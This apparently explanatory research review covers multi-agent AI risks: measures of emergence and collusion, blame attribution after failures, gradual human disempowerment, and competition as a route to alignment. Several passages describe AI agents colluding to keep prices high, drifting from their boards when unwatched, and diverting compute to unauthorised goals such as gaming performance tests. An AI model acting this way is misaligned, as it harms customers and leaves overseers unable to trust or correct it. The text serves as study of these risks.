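Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails every round, and their picks alternate between matching and differing. If each agent's own picks look random, you can't use either agent's picks alone to predict whether the next picks will match. You can predict this with certainty if you know whether the current picks match, so $S$ is 1 bit.

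Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that each guessed a number, trying to make the sum equal a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low, not the others' guesses or the size of the group. If they all adjust their guesses in the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by taking different roles.

Across 600 groups, $S$ was above zero on average under all three sets of instructions. The guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only when the agents were given personas and asked to think about what others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly.

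The measure has serious gaps as a warning system for markets. Only about 3.5% of the groups gave a significant result individually, when chance would give about 5%. The evidence therefore comes from pooling hundreds of groups, but an overseer may have only one market to watch.

The measure can also miss price-fixing. If two sellers switch together between a high and a low price, each seller's price alone predicts the next price perfectly, and $S$ is $1-2=-1$. If both hold a constant high price, $S$ is zero, because a constant carries no information. Riedl designed the test to study teamwork, and notes that agents who duplicate one another can push the score below zero. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests for anyone who claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The recommendation is sensible, but a positive result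 doesn't distinguish a good team from a cartel.

### Which agent is to blame?

After a failure, an overseer might want to know which agent to correct. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). The best automated method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. The models they tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

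A more capable model wouldn't help if no single agent was responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the step at fault as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable, and attributes the failure to the agent that acted then. That works when one agent deletes a file that the others need. But suppose ten payment firms drop their fraud safeguards one after another, and the payment system fails once seven have done so. If nobody can restore a safeguard in time, the seventh firm is at fault under this definition, though the first six did the same thing. Another test is to undo one firm's action and see whether the failure disappears. If all ten firms have dropped their safeguards, no firm is at fault under this test, because restoring one firm's safeguards still leaves nine firms without them and the system still fails.

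### Could one simulate the whole market?

There is a strong objection to treating these failures as hidden from inspection. If we knew everything about every model, as well as the market's rules, we could work out what they would do together. In a Markov game, the agents' policies $\pi_i$ and the rules' transition probabilities $P$ determine how likely each next situation $s'$ is. If the agents choose independently, then

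$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a P(s'\mid s,a)\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

Applying this repeatedly from a known situation gives the probability of every possible future. If the rules also specify which agents fail and which are copied, the calculation includes selection.

The objection is correct in principle. We can easily predict what the two price-matching sellers will do once we know both rules and the starting price, and Pilgrim and colleagues found their silent calculators by running a simulation. But accepting the objection means accepting that reading one model isn't enough. Interpretability also becomes less important, because an overseer can run the agents together without understanding their internals.

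Simulating every combination of sellers is expensive because there are so many. If sellers choose among five models and ten sets of instructions, there are 50 types of agent and more than three million possible line-ups of five sellers. Running each line-up once for 300 rounds would take about 4.7 billion calls to a model, or $47 million at a cent per call. A random sample of 3,000 line-ups would cost about $45,000 and reveal any common failure, but it would have a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one line-up in 10,000.

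Secrecy hinders probes more than simulation. Mohsin and Rahman's method needs every agent's activations, which developers of closed models don't provide to outsiders. A regulator could run a simulation through the interfaces that customers already use, but would still need each firm's instructions, data and costs. Firms have good reason to keep these from competitors, and sellers that know one another's pricing rules may find it easier to keep prices high. A regulator or marketplace would therefore have to collect the information confidentially.

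Small differences can also change the result. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 competed under one set of instructions in Lee and Park's experiment, their collusion score, where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. The runs differed only in their random starting prices and the model's own randomness. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that mixing different kinds of agent usually weakened collusion, but a large model and a small one could reinforce it by becoming leader and follower. A simulation with slightly wrong instructions or participants could therefore be badly wrong about prices. Repeated runs can show the range of likely outcomes, provided the simulated agents resemble the real ones.

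Simulation is most practical where one organisation controls all the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case and recommends starting with simulations, then gradually exposing the system to real consequences. It excludes open markets, where participants come and go and no single organisation controls them all.

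Interpretability can still help explain what a simulation finds. If simulated sellers keep prices high, researchers could suppress one seller's tendency to respond to price cuts, run the market again and see whether prices fall. Mohsin and Rahman took this approach in their erasure experiment, where they changed individual agents and measured the committee's vote. An exchange could do the same with its members' trading agents if the members agreed to give it access to the agents' internals.

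## Could people lose influence over the economy without any AI disobeying?

Finding a harmful pattern in a market helps only if somebody can act on it. At present, customers can stop buying, workers can strike and voters can change the law. Several researchers argue that competition could weaken all these powers even if every AI system follows its instructions.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, Critch (2021) imagines competing firms selling office software that studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities then trade mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster. With robots to build what they need,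 they become a "production web" that can operate without any outside input.

For a long time this looks like a success. Customers get cheap goods and former employees get generous retirement packages, so nobody can prove harm in court. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

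Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what, but it always ends the same way. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, whereas in the first version companies abandon banks for digital currencies. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

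Competition similarly keeps the production web going, because customers leave any company that slows down. Critch therefore wants both to give each AI better goals and to reduce the pressure to produce.

### When would an aligned firm turn against its owners?

Christiano objected that Critch's story depends on ordinary misalignment. In the story, the companies' real objectives are whatever their training for productive business happened to instil, so they never fully served their shareholders. Christiano argued that if each firm's AI did serve its shareholders, the firm would still automate, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of its earnings, but the shareholders would own its wealth and could take it out and spend it. If food or oxygen ran short, they would want some, and their firms would work as hard to supply it as they had worked to build factories. He asked which decision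 an aligned firm would make against the people it serves.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it, as when boards give up meetings with their AI chief executives to keep pace with rivals. Critch warned against treating an alignment of 0.9999 as if it were 1, because small losses multiply. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a firm's alignment with its board, only 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. If a meeting after every 100 decisions fully restored alignment, it would stay at 99% or above.

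Christiano sees an AI that drifts from its board's wishes whenever the board stops watching as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. If that research succeeded, boards would need few meetings and would gain little by skipping them.

The two also disagreed about how much a firm gains by neglecting people's interests. Christiano thought the gain was tiny. Imagine owners who reinvest 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. If everyone earns the same return, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, their share of it has been multiplied by

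$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99-1}\approx0.69.$$

They have lost about a third of their share (Christiano's rough figure was half) but are thousands of times richer. Owners who reinvest only 25%, roughly today's global savings rate, keep about a thousandth of their share but still end up ten times richer than they started.

Critch was more worried about advantages too small to alarm regulators, which could add up over time. Suppose two societies both value human life, but a faction in one puts efficiency above everything else. The faction makes its society more productive, and the other society copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why this faction would outgrow people who invest just as much in order to help humanity later. Critch answered that production is a simple goal, so groups that pursue it can cooperate more easily than groups with complicated values. Christiano doubted this, since an American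 manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese rivals would lose business to them, and he and Critch didn't reach agreement.

Christiano has the stronger argument about shareholders, because firms that faithfully served them wouldn't let them starve. But a firm can raise its share price by polluting the town where some of its shareholders live, so it can serve people as investors while harming them in other ways. A bigger problem is that many people own few shares or none. The savings calculation and the strategy-stealing assumption apply only to people who have something to invest. Somebody who lives only on wages and loses them is left with no share of the economy, however fast it grows.

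### An economy that doesn't need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so treating people too badly damages the systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence is easy to underrate, because nobody has seen an economy without it.

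A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and the customer has money because somebody pays for their work too. If AI did all this work more cheaply, most people would no longer have wages to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies that kept their human staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI.

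People might become less useful even before AI could replace them. Training an accountant takes years, and students and employers may not bother if they expect AI to do the job soon. The resulting shortage of accountants would give companies another reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, while in the absolute kind they can't afford necessities because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. People may disagree about how bad the relative kind would be. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that some versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society expertly, and that the danger lies in handing over control without meaning to.

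It may be hard to detect early that people are losing influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Rising wages therefore wouldn't refute the argument, which also makes it hard to test in time.

### Labour's share in late 2026

American workers are receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour's share of output in businesses outside farming at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reported that this share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. On a measure covering the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic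 income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

So far this is a relative loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay, after inflation, rose 0.7% over the year while output per hour rose 2.4%. Total hours worked have grown by about 0.4% a year since the end of 2019, so work in general isn't disappearing. White-collar employment could still have fallen, if other kinds of work grew enough to make up for it.

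None of this shows that AI is responsible. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr pointed out that labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low, Fed's Barr says*, 2026). Most of the decline therefore came before today's AI.

Income is also an imperfect measure of influence. A worker whose pension fund owns shares may lose wages and gain dividends. Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share as stable at around 60% for over a century, which doesn't fit the bureau's series. They also noted that consumer spending has stayed at around 70% of the US economy. Companies therefore kept producing mainly for consumers as labour's share fell, though richer consumers may account for more of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of the economy separately from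 labour's and capital's, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### States and cultures

Governments also depend on people for tax revenue. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue by taxing workers. A policy that makes them 10% less productive costs it $8. If taxes on AI profits later supply $95 of every $100 and workers supply the other $5, the same policy costs it 50 cents. The government then has much less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking much of their citizens.

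Rulers also need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. Replacing them with an AI system that always obeyed its principal would remove this check on rulers, so a perfectly obedient AI could be more dangerous in this respect than an unreliable one. Citizens could still vote, but a government that could predict and prevent every protest would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

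The cultural argument is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruin a community tend to disappear with it. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation whatever happened to the people who held them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which became training data, and a few lines of text could later produce similar behaviour in another company's model. It did little harm, and developers now usually train their products to avoid it. The case shows that AI systems can pass on a pattern of behaviour, but people also spread this one because they found it entertaining.

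These losses could reinforce one another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. If automated companies did the same, people would lose some of their ability to correct the economy through politics. Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If a government replaced lost wages with a public income, people would rely on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

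Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes the feedback that makes matters worse but omits the feedback that would slow them down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it years before it can. Jedlička thinks the result could be serious social conflict, with sudden reversals and different outcomes in different countries.

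This makes an unopposed decline less likely. But the opposition could still lose, and strikes become less effective as companies need fewer workers. Resistance has the best chance of succeeding early, when the harm is hardest to demonstrate.

### How much do the owners of AI need everyone else?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much AI must continue to depend on people for them to be better off than they were before AI. The model describes a bargain between humans and AI over a fixed stock of resources. Mohseni notes that if AI remains an obedient tool, the bargain is really between the people who control it and everyone else. In that case, the model describes how much the owners of AI will give to everyone else.

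The public gets a share $x$ of the resources, and the owners' AI systems use the rest. Two shares matter:

- $\bar x$ is the share that sustains the human work, institutions and infrastructure that the AI systems use.
- $x_h$ is the share that makes the public as well off as before AI.

If the public gets less than $\bar x$, the AI systems produce a fraction $\theta$ of what they otherwise would with the same resources. This fraction measures their independence, from 0 if they can do nothing without people to 1 if they don't need people.

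Suppose the owners care only about output, and the AI systems would produce $\kappa$ if they had all the resources and full human support. Giving the public a share $x$ of at least $\bar x$ leaves the owners with $\kappa(1-x)$. Giving it nothing leaves them with $\kappa\theta$. Owners therefore gain from the arrangement only if $x<1-\theta$, and the public gains only if $x>x_h$. Both can gain only if

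$$\theta<1-\max(\bar x,\,x_h).$$

Let $\bar x$ be 0.3, $x_h$ be 0.2 and $\kappa$ be 100. The larger share is 0.3, so the limit is 0.7.

| Independence $\theta$ | Output if the public gets nothing | Output if the public gets 0.3 | Shares that benefit both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 70 | 0.3 up to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 0.3 up to 0.5 |
| 0.69 | 69 | 70 | 0.3 up to 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | None |

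In the last row, the owners wouldn't offer 0.25 either, although the public needs only 0.2. A share of 0.25 is too small to sustain human work, so the owners would give up a quarter of the resources and get nothing in return.

Doubling $\kappa$ doubles all the output figures but changes no decision. In this model, more capable AI therefore hurts the public only if it also becomes more independent or strengthens its owners' bargaining position. Mohseni assumes both will happen but doesn't prove it. If new tasks for people keep appearing, independence may never reach the limit.

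The two sides may not reach a deal that benefits both, even if one exists. If $\theta$ is 0.5, owners with all the bargaining power pay only 0.3. The public is still better off than before AI, because it needs only 0.2. If sustaining human work takes just 0.1, the limit rises to 0.8, but powerful owners may then pay 0.1, half of what the public needs. People might accept this because refusing would leave them with even less, for instance if the owners can outbid them for land and energy.

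Rival owners who need the same people can bid up those people's share, but never above $1-\theta$. If the owners can buy the same work from several groups, those groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Bargaining power then belongs to whoever supplies something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, rather than to workers in general.

People who are no longer needed may still be able to cause damage. With $\theta=1$, the public can keep its former standard of living only if the owners would lose more than the share $x_h$ in a conflict. In the example, a threat to destroy 25% of output would be enough. But if output grew tenfold and the possible damage stayed the same, the public could threaten only 2.5% of output.

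### What if some owners are generous?

Some owners will want to share what they have, whether or not they need anyone. Mohseni asks whether their generosity would survive market selection. Suppose generous firms leave the public 30% of their resources, selfish firms leave nothing, and firms grow in proportion to what they keep. Monitors catch a selfish firm with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. On average it loses $\sigma q$, so selfish firms spread if

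$$\sigma q<0.3.$$

If monitors catch half of the selfish firms and take half of each caught firm's resources, selfish firms lose 25% on average and spread. If the monitors take 80%, the average loss is 40% and selfish firms die out. The penalty could be a fine, a tax bill or the loss of customers.

The outcome is less stable if the monitors come from the same population as the firms they watch. Suppose an all-honest group of monitors would catch half of the selfish firms, but selfish monitors report nobody. With the 80% penalty, selfish firms still die out if they start below 25% of the population. If they start above 25%, they take over because there are too few honest monitors to stop them.

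This model leaves out the shocks that make helping people worthwhile in Lo and Zhao's model, so generosity brings the firm no benefit. The result also depends heavily on what generosity costs. If Christiano is right that people need only a tiny fraction of a much larger economy, generous firms might give up 1%, and an average penalty slightly above 1%, which a tax office could manage, would protect them. If people need 30%, enforcement has to be very good.

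### Ownership and law

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people don't need to remain useful. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing life among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect their skills to be worth much there, and care mostly that the inhabitants respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people, even a modest "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

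This argument relies mainly on the same laws applying to everyone. Automated companies need contracts and property rights to trade with one another, and a court that let them seize a pensioner's shares would make their own property less secure. Mohseni replies that once people have lost their leverage, somebody must still enforce the law for them. If AI systems enforce it, people's safety depends on how those systems behave, so alignment is still necessary.

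If AI is obedient, Hanson's argument depends on government. Courts and police that use faithful AI systems could protect property very well, as long as whoever instructs them wants to. Today's pensioners have this protection partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire too. Protecting property would also do little for people who own none when automation arrives.

### Will people still find work?

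Smith (2026) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every one of them. Suppose an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. If the same computing power could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it to see the patient would waste $1,000, so it makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds as long as computing power is limited, however cheap it becomes.

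Smith describes an important exception, which arises because computing and people both need energy and land. If the energy that supports the human doctor for an hour could run additional computing worth $300, the owners of AI could afford to outbid the doctor for it. Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived but no longer earned enough to cover their upkeep. Smith thinks chipmaking has other bottlenecks that extra energy can't remove, such as the cost of factories, which doubles about every four years. He also favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

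Comparative advantage ensures that human work adds something, but Mohseni's condition requires it to add a minimum amount. In the example with a limit of 0.7, the condition is met only if AI systems would lose more than 30% of their output without people. Doctors also compete with one another for patients, so their pay could be far below the $200 that an appointment is worth.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested that human work may also last because people care about other people. Parents may prefer a human teacher even if an AI teaches better, and this advantage wouldn't shrink as AI improved. But the teacher gets paid only if the parents have money. If most income went to the owners of AI, demand for human teachers, nurses and musicians would depend largely on how many the owners wanted to hire.

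### Can voters redistribute the gains?

If wages disappeared, a low tax could replace them. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the population stayed the same, a 10% tax on output, shared equally, would give each person as much as the old economy produced per head. Smith expects governments to impose taxes or limit AI's use of resources before people starve, since societies rarely allow a few owners to take everything.

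The tax must also survive once the government no longer needs its citizens' work. States that rely little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them, though not always. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can last if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens, so it is an imperfect test of what happens when a government no longer needs them.

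Mohseni similarly recommends making binding agreements while people can still stop the development of more independent AI, because the owners would have more power to set the terms later. A country could, for example, give every citizen shares in AI companies now, while the companies still need its workers, power stations and permits. The shares would pay an income even if wages vanished, but they would need protection from a future government that tried to take them back. If AI systems did the work of the police and the courts, that protection would depend on whose orders the systems accepted.

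## Can competition make misaligned AI systems serve people?

Many of the market failures described so far involve AI systems that serve their owners faithfully. But competition might also get good results for people from AI systems that don't share their goals. If so, people may not need any single AI to be perfectly aligned.

### Biases that cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who asks several medical AI systems what to prescribe. Each system belongs to a drug maker and favours better treatments, but it also favours its maker's drug. None is well aligned with the doctor, yet their biases can cancel out because each drug has only one maker.

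Suppose there are three drugs, and each suits a third of patients. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and a wrong one is worth 7. Each drug's maker and the maker's AI value the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 6 if the doctor prescribes that drug. For a patient who needs drug A, the values are as follows.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to the patient** | 10 | 7 | 7 |
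| **Value to A's AI** | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| **Value to B's AI** | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| **Value to C's AI** | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| **Average of the three AIs** | 12 | 9 | 9 |

With no rivals, each AI would recommend its own drug to everybody. But the average value the AIs place on each drug is exactly 2 above its value to the patient, so ranking the drugs by that average gives the same order as the doctor's ranking.

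More generally, let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from action $a$ in situation $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ company $i$'s utility. Collina and colleagues require weights $w_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and situation

$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

In other words, the user's preferences must be close to a weighted mixture of the companies' preferences. In the drug example, each weight is one third, $c$ is −2, and the error $\varepsilon$ is zero.

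Competition turns this mixture into good advice. Suppose the doctor tests the three systems and uses the one that gives her patients the best results. If each always recommends its own maker's drug, her patients get an average of 8 whichever she picks. Suppose she picks A's. B's maker sells nothing and values this outcome at 8. It can win her over with an AI that recommends drug A to patients who need it and drug B to everyone else. Her patients' average rises to 9, and B's maker values this outcome at 13. C's maker can then offer an AI that recommends the right drug every time. The patients' average rises to 10, and C's maker values this at 12, compared with 9 if it does nothing. No maker can now win the doctor back with a less honest AI.

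The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose the market has settled and the user is more than $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI. Any company could win the user by offering such an AI. None has, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one a perfectly aligned AI would produce. The same must then hold for every weighted average of the companies' preferences. But one of those averages is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own preferences, so the user can't be more than $2\varepsilon$ worse off.

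The condition doesn't require any company to be benevolent, and nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof. A new company with terrible goals doesn't weaken the guarantee, because its weight can be zero, and one with unusual goals may make the condition easier to meet.

### What the guarantees require

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result, which differ in how the user interacts with the AI systems. Each version holds in every equilibrium.

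| What the user does | What else must hold | How close the user gets to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every AI and makes the best possible use of the answers | A single perfectly aligned AI could tell the user exactly which action is best | Within $2\varepsilon$ |
| Reports honest estimates to every AI, and usually but not always picks the action that looks best | The user's information and the AIs' information largely overlap, and conversations are long enough | Within $2\varepsilon$, plus errors from the conversation and the choice |
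| Tests every AI, then uses only the one that gives the best results | Nothing further | Within $2\varepsilon$ |

The version with honest estimates has the most realistic user, but its conversations are far too long to be realistic. With three possible actions, the proof needs about 90 trillion rounds to ensure that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, nine times out of ten. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The version in which the user tests the systems and picks one is more practical, since many businesses choose a supplier this way.

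All three versions assume that companies fix their AI's behaviour in advance, as they roughly do when they release a model with fixed weights. Collina and colleagues expect this assumption to fit less well as AI agents remember more and adapt over time. The versions also assume that the user knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says. Finally, they assume that companies care only about what the user ends up doing, so they gain nothing merely from being chosen. This last assumption fits a drug maker better than a company that earns its money from subscriptions.

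The companies must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show that consulting opposed advisers isn't enough, using the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' interests add up to the judge's. But suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows nothing will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent and half of the guilty ones too, which is just truthful enough for the judge to acquit those defendants. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if he convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer. Full information would give him 2.

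### Does the mixture exist in practice?

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models fit people's preferences better than single models. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an ordinary person, then scored them again under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted mixture of the 100 versions had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. In another test, 100 versions of a simulated film viewer tried to match people's average film ratings, and the best mixture reduced the error by about 71%. In that test, a simple average did worse than the best single viewer, so the weights matter. The results were similar when the researchers used six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios.

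A more realistic test used nine language models and the survey answers of individual Americans. The best mixture again fitted people better than the best single model, and the fit generally improved as the researchers added models.

These tests support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts. They don't show that the theorem's condition holds, because they measure average errors and the theorem limits the largest error. The models in these tests also weren't competing. Collina and colleagues simulated competition separately, in small markets with up to six AI systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better, and in most cases much of the improvement came from adding a second AI.

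### Many users and one product

The drug example has one doctor, but companies sell to many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users and finds that the outcome depends on whether an AI can treat each one differently.

Suppose two customers, Maya and Leo, want to know the same fact. Company 1 does business with Maya and competes with Leo, so it gains 1 if Maya learns the fact and 3 if Leo doesn't. Company 2 is in the reverse position, gaining 1 if Leo learns the fact and 3 if Maya doesn't. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, telling one customer means telling both. Each company then gets 1 if both customers know the fact and 3 if neither does, so both companies keep quiet.

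If the companies can personalise their products, company 1 can tell Maya alone and company 2 can tell Leo alone.

| Gains of companies 1 and 2 | 2 tells Leo | 2 tells nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **1 tells Maya** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **1 tells nobody** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each company gains by telling its own customer the fact, regardless of what the other company does, so both customers learn it. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the payment firms that dropped their safeguards, but here the customers benefit.

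Collina and colleagues prove that with personalisation, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI that knows what all the companies know. This holds if each company's interests split into a separate part for each user, and each user's preferences are close to a mixture of the parts that concern them. New users don't weaken the guarantee for existing ones, whereas without personalisation, a new user whom a company wants to keep uninformed can leave everyone uninformed.

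A single product for everybody can still work if every company can tell its users everything it knows and wants them to do well, even if it cares far more about some than others. In polling data, this stronger condition was harder to meet, with errors roughly 30–40% larger. Among political groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match.

The result for a single product covers open-weight models, since every user downloads the same one, but it doesn't cover versions that users modify. Personalisation gives a company more ways to mislead a particular user, so the guarantee depends heavily on that user being able to tell which AI really helps.

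### When the biases don't cancel

A bias that every company shares remains in every mixture. If all three drug makers also earned 2 from any prescription, whoever made the drug, each weighted average would include that extra 2, and the doctor would get no help in deciding when to prescribe nothing. AI companies generally all benefit when people use their products more, so competition among them won't cancel a bias towards heavy use.

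Honest mistakes cancel out only if there are enough independent ones. Suppose every company tries to match the user's preferences and misses at random. With 100 combinations of action and situation, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 independent AI systems to be 95% sure that their simple average is never off by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With five systems, the limit at the same confidence is 0.91, which is almost no guarantee. Weighting the systems better would reduce the error, but different models often make the same mistakes, which would increase it.

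The market may also become less varied. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Raghavan that competition between generative models tends to make their content more alike, although stronger competition can counteract this.

Collusion matters more in some cases than in others. The three drug makers can't all gain by agreeing to give worse advice, because their average value is always the patient's plus 2. Maya's and Leo's suppliers can both gain from colluding, because both prefer a market in which nobody learns anything. If they deal with each other repeatedly, fear of retaliation could keep them both quiet, just as it can keep prices high. The model also leaves out prices, which all sellers would like to be higher.

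Small mistakes by users do limited damage. Suppose the doctor's estimate of how much an AI helps is never off by more than $\eta$. A company that switched to a perfectly aligned AI would still win her business if the switch improved her results by more than $2\eta$, so she loses at most the larger of $2\varepsilon$ and $2\eta$. But if she makes large mistakes because she judges an AI by how convincing it sounds, companies will compete to make their AIs sound convincing. El and Zou found that training small models for an audience's approval often made them less truthful.

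Finally, even a perfect result serves only the user. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics freely to keep patients happy would get excellent help doing so, while everyone else would face more resistant bacteria.

### When neglecting work becomes expensive

In the drug example, AI systems compete for a user's choice. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether prices can restrain AI agents that already work for a firm. The owner gives an agent computing capacity $A$. The agent uses part of it, $a$, for the firm's work and diverts the rest, $b=A-a$, to an unauthorised task. For example, an agent assigned to write software might work on passing performance tests without delivering what the firm needs.

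The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until the expected profit lost from diverting a little more equals the extra score gained:

$$m\,\Pi_a=\frac{\psi}{b_0+b}.$$

On the left side, $\Pi_a$ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and $m$ is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after possible disasters. The right side is the extra score from one more diverted unit. The weight $\psi$ measures how much the agent values the score, and $b_0$ affects how quickly further diversion stops being worthwhile.

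Diversion makes useful AI work scarcer and therefore more valuable, which gives the agent more reason to return to its job. Falling wages strengthen this effect. Firms want fewer workers when there is less useful AI to work alongside them, so wages fall and the remaining AI work earns more. With Pinter's illustrative values, halving useful capacity raises the profit from an extra unit by about 59% if wages stay the same and 74% once they have fallen.

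In the same case, this restraint lowers both output and wages by 13%. It also works only on an agent that cares about the firm's profit, because an agent that valued only its score would ignore the higher return on useful work.

### How shared risk weakens the restraint

Diversion may also endanger other firms, for instance if agents break into shared systems. Pinter assumes that total diversion $X$ causes a common disaster with probability $q=1-e^{-\xi X}$, and that people keep only a fraction $\rho$ of output if it happens. A firm therefore expects to keep the share $m=1-q+\rho q$ of its profit. The disaster does not affect the agent's score. As agents divert more, $m$ falls and useful work becomes less rewarding compared with the score, so agents divert still more.

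This feedback can support two very different stable outcomes with the same agents and technology. In Pinter's illustration, $\psi$ is 0.023, $\xi$ is 5 and $\rho$ is 0.01.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit the firm expects to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Profit from an extra useful unit, before any disaster | 0.2 | 1.0 |
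| The same profit, allowing for disasters | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the bad outcome, useful work is about five times as valuable, but the firm expects to keep almost none of the profit. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable because small changes in what agents expect of one another push them towards one of the other two equilibria.

Pinter's main model assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. If one provider's AI directed capacity at many firms, it would have more reason to divert capacity because diversion lowers the wages those firms pay, but less reason because diversion endangers all their profits. Either effect can be larger, so having fewer independent agents could make matters better or worse.

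### Too much AI in one place, too little in another

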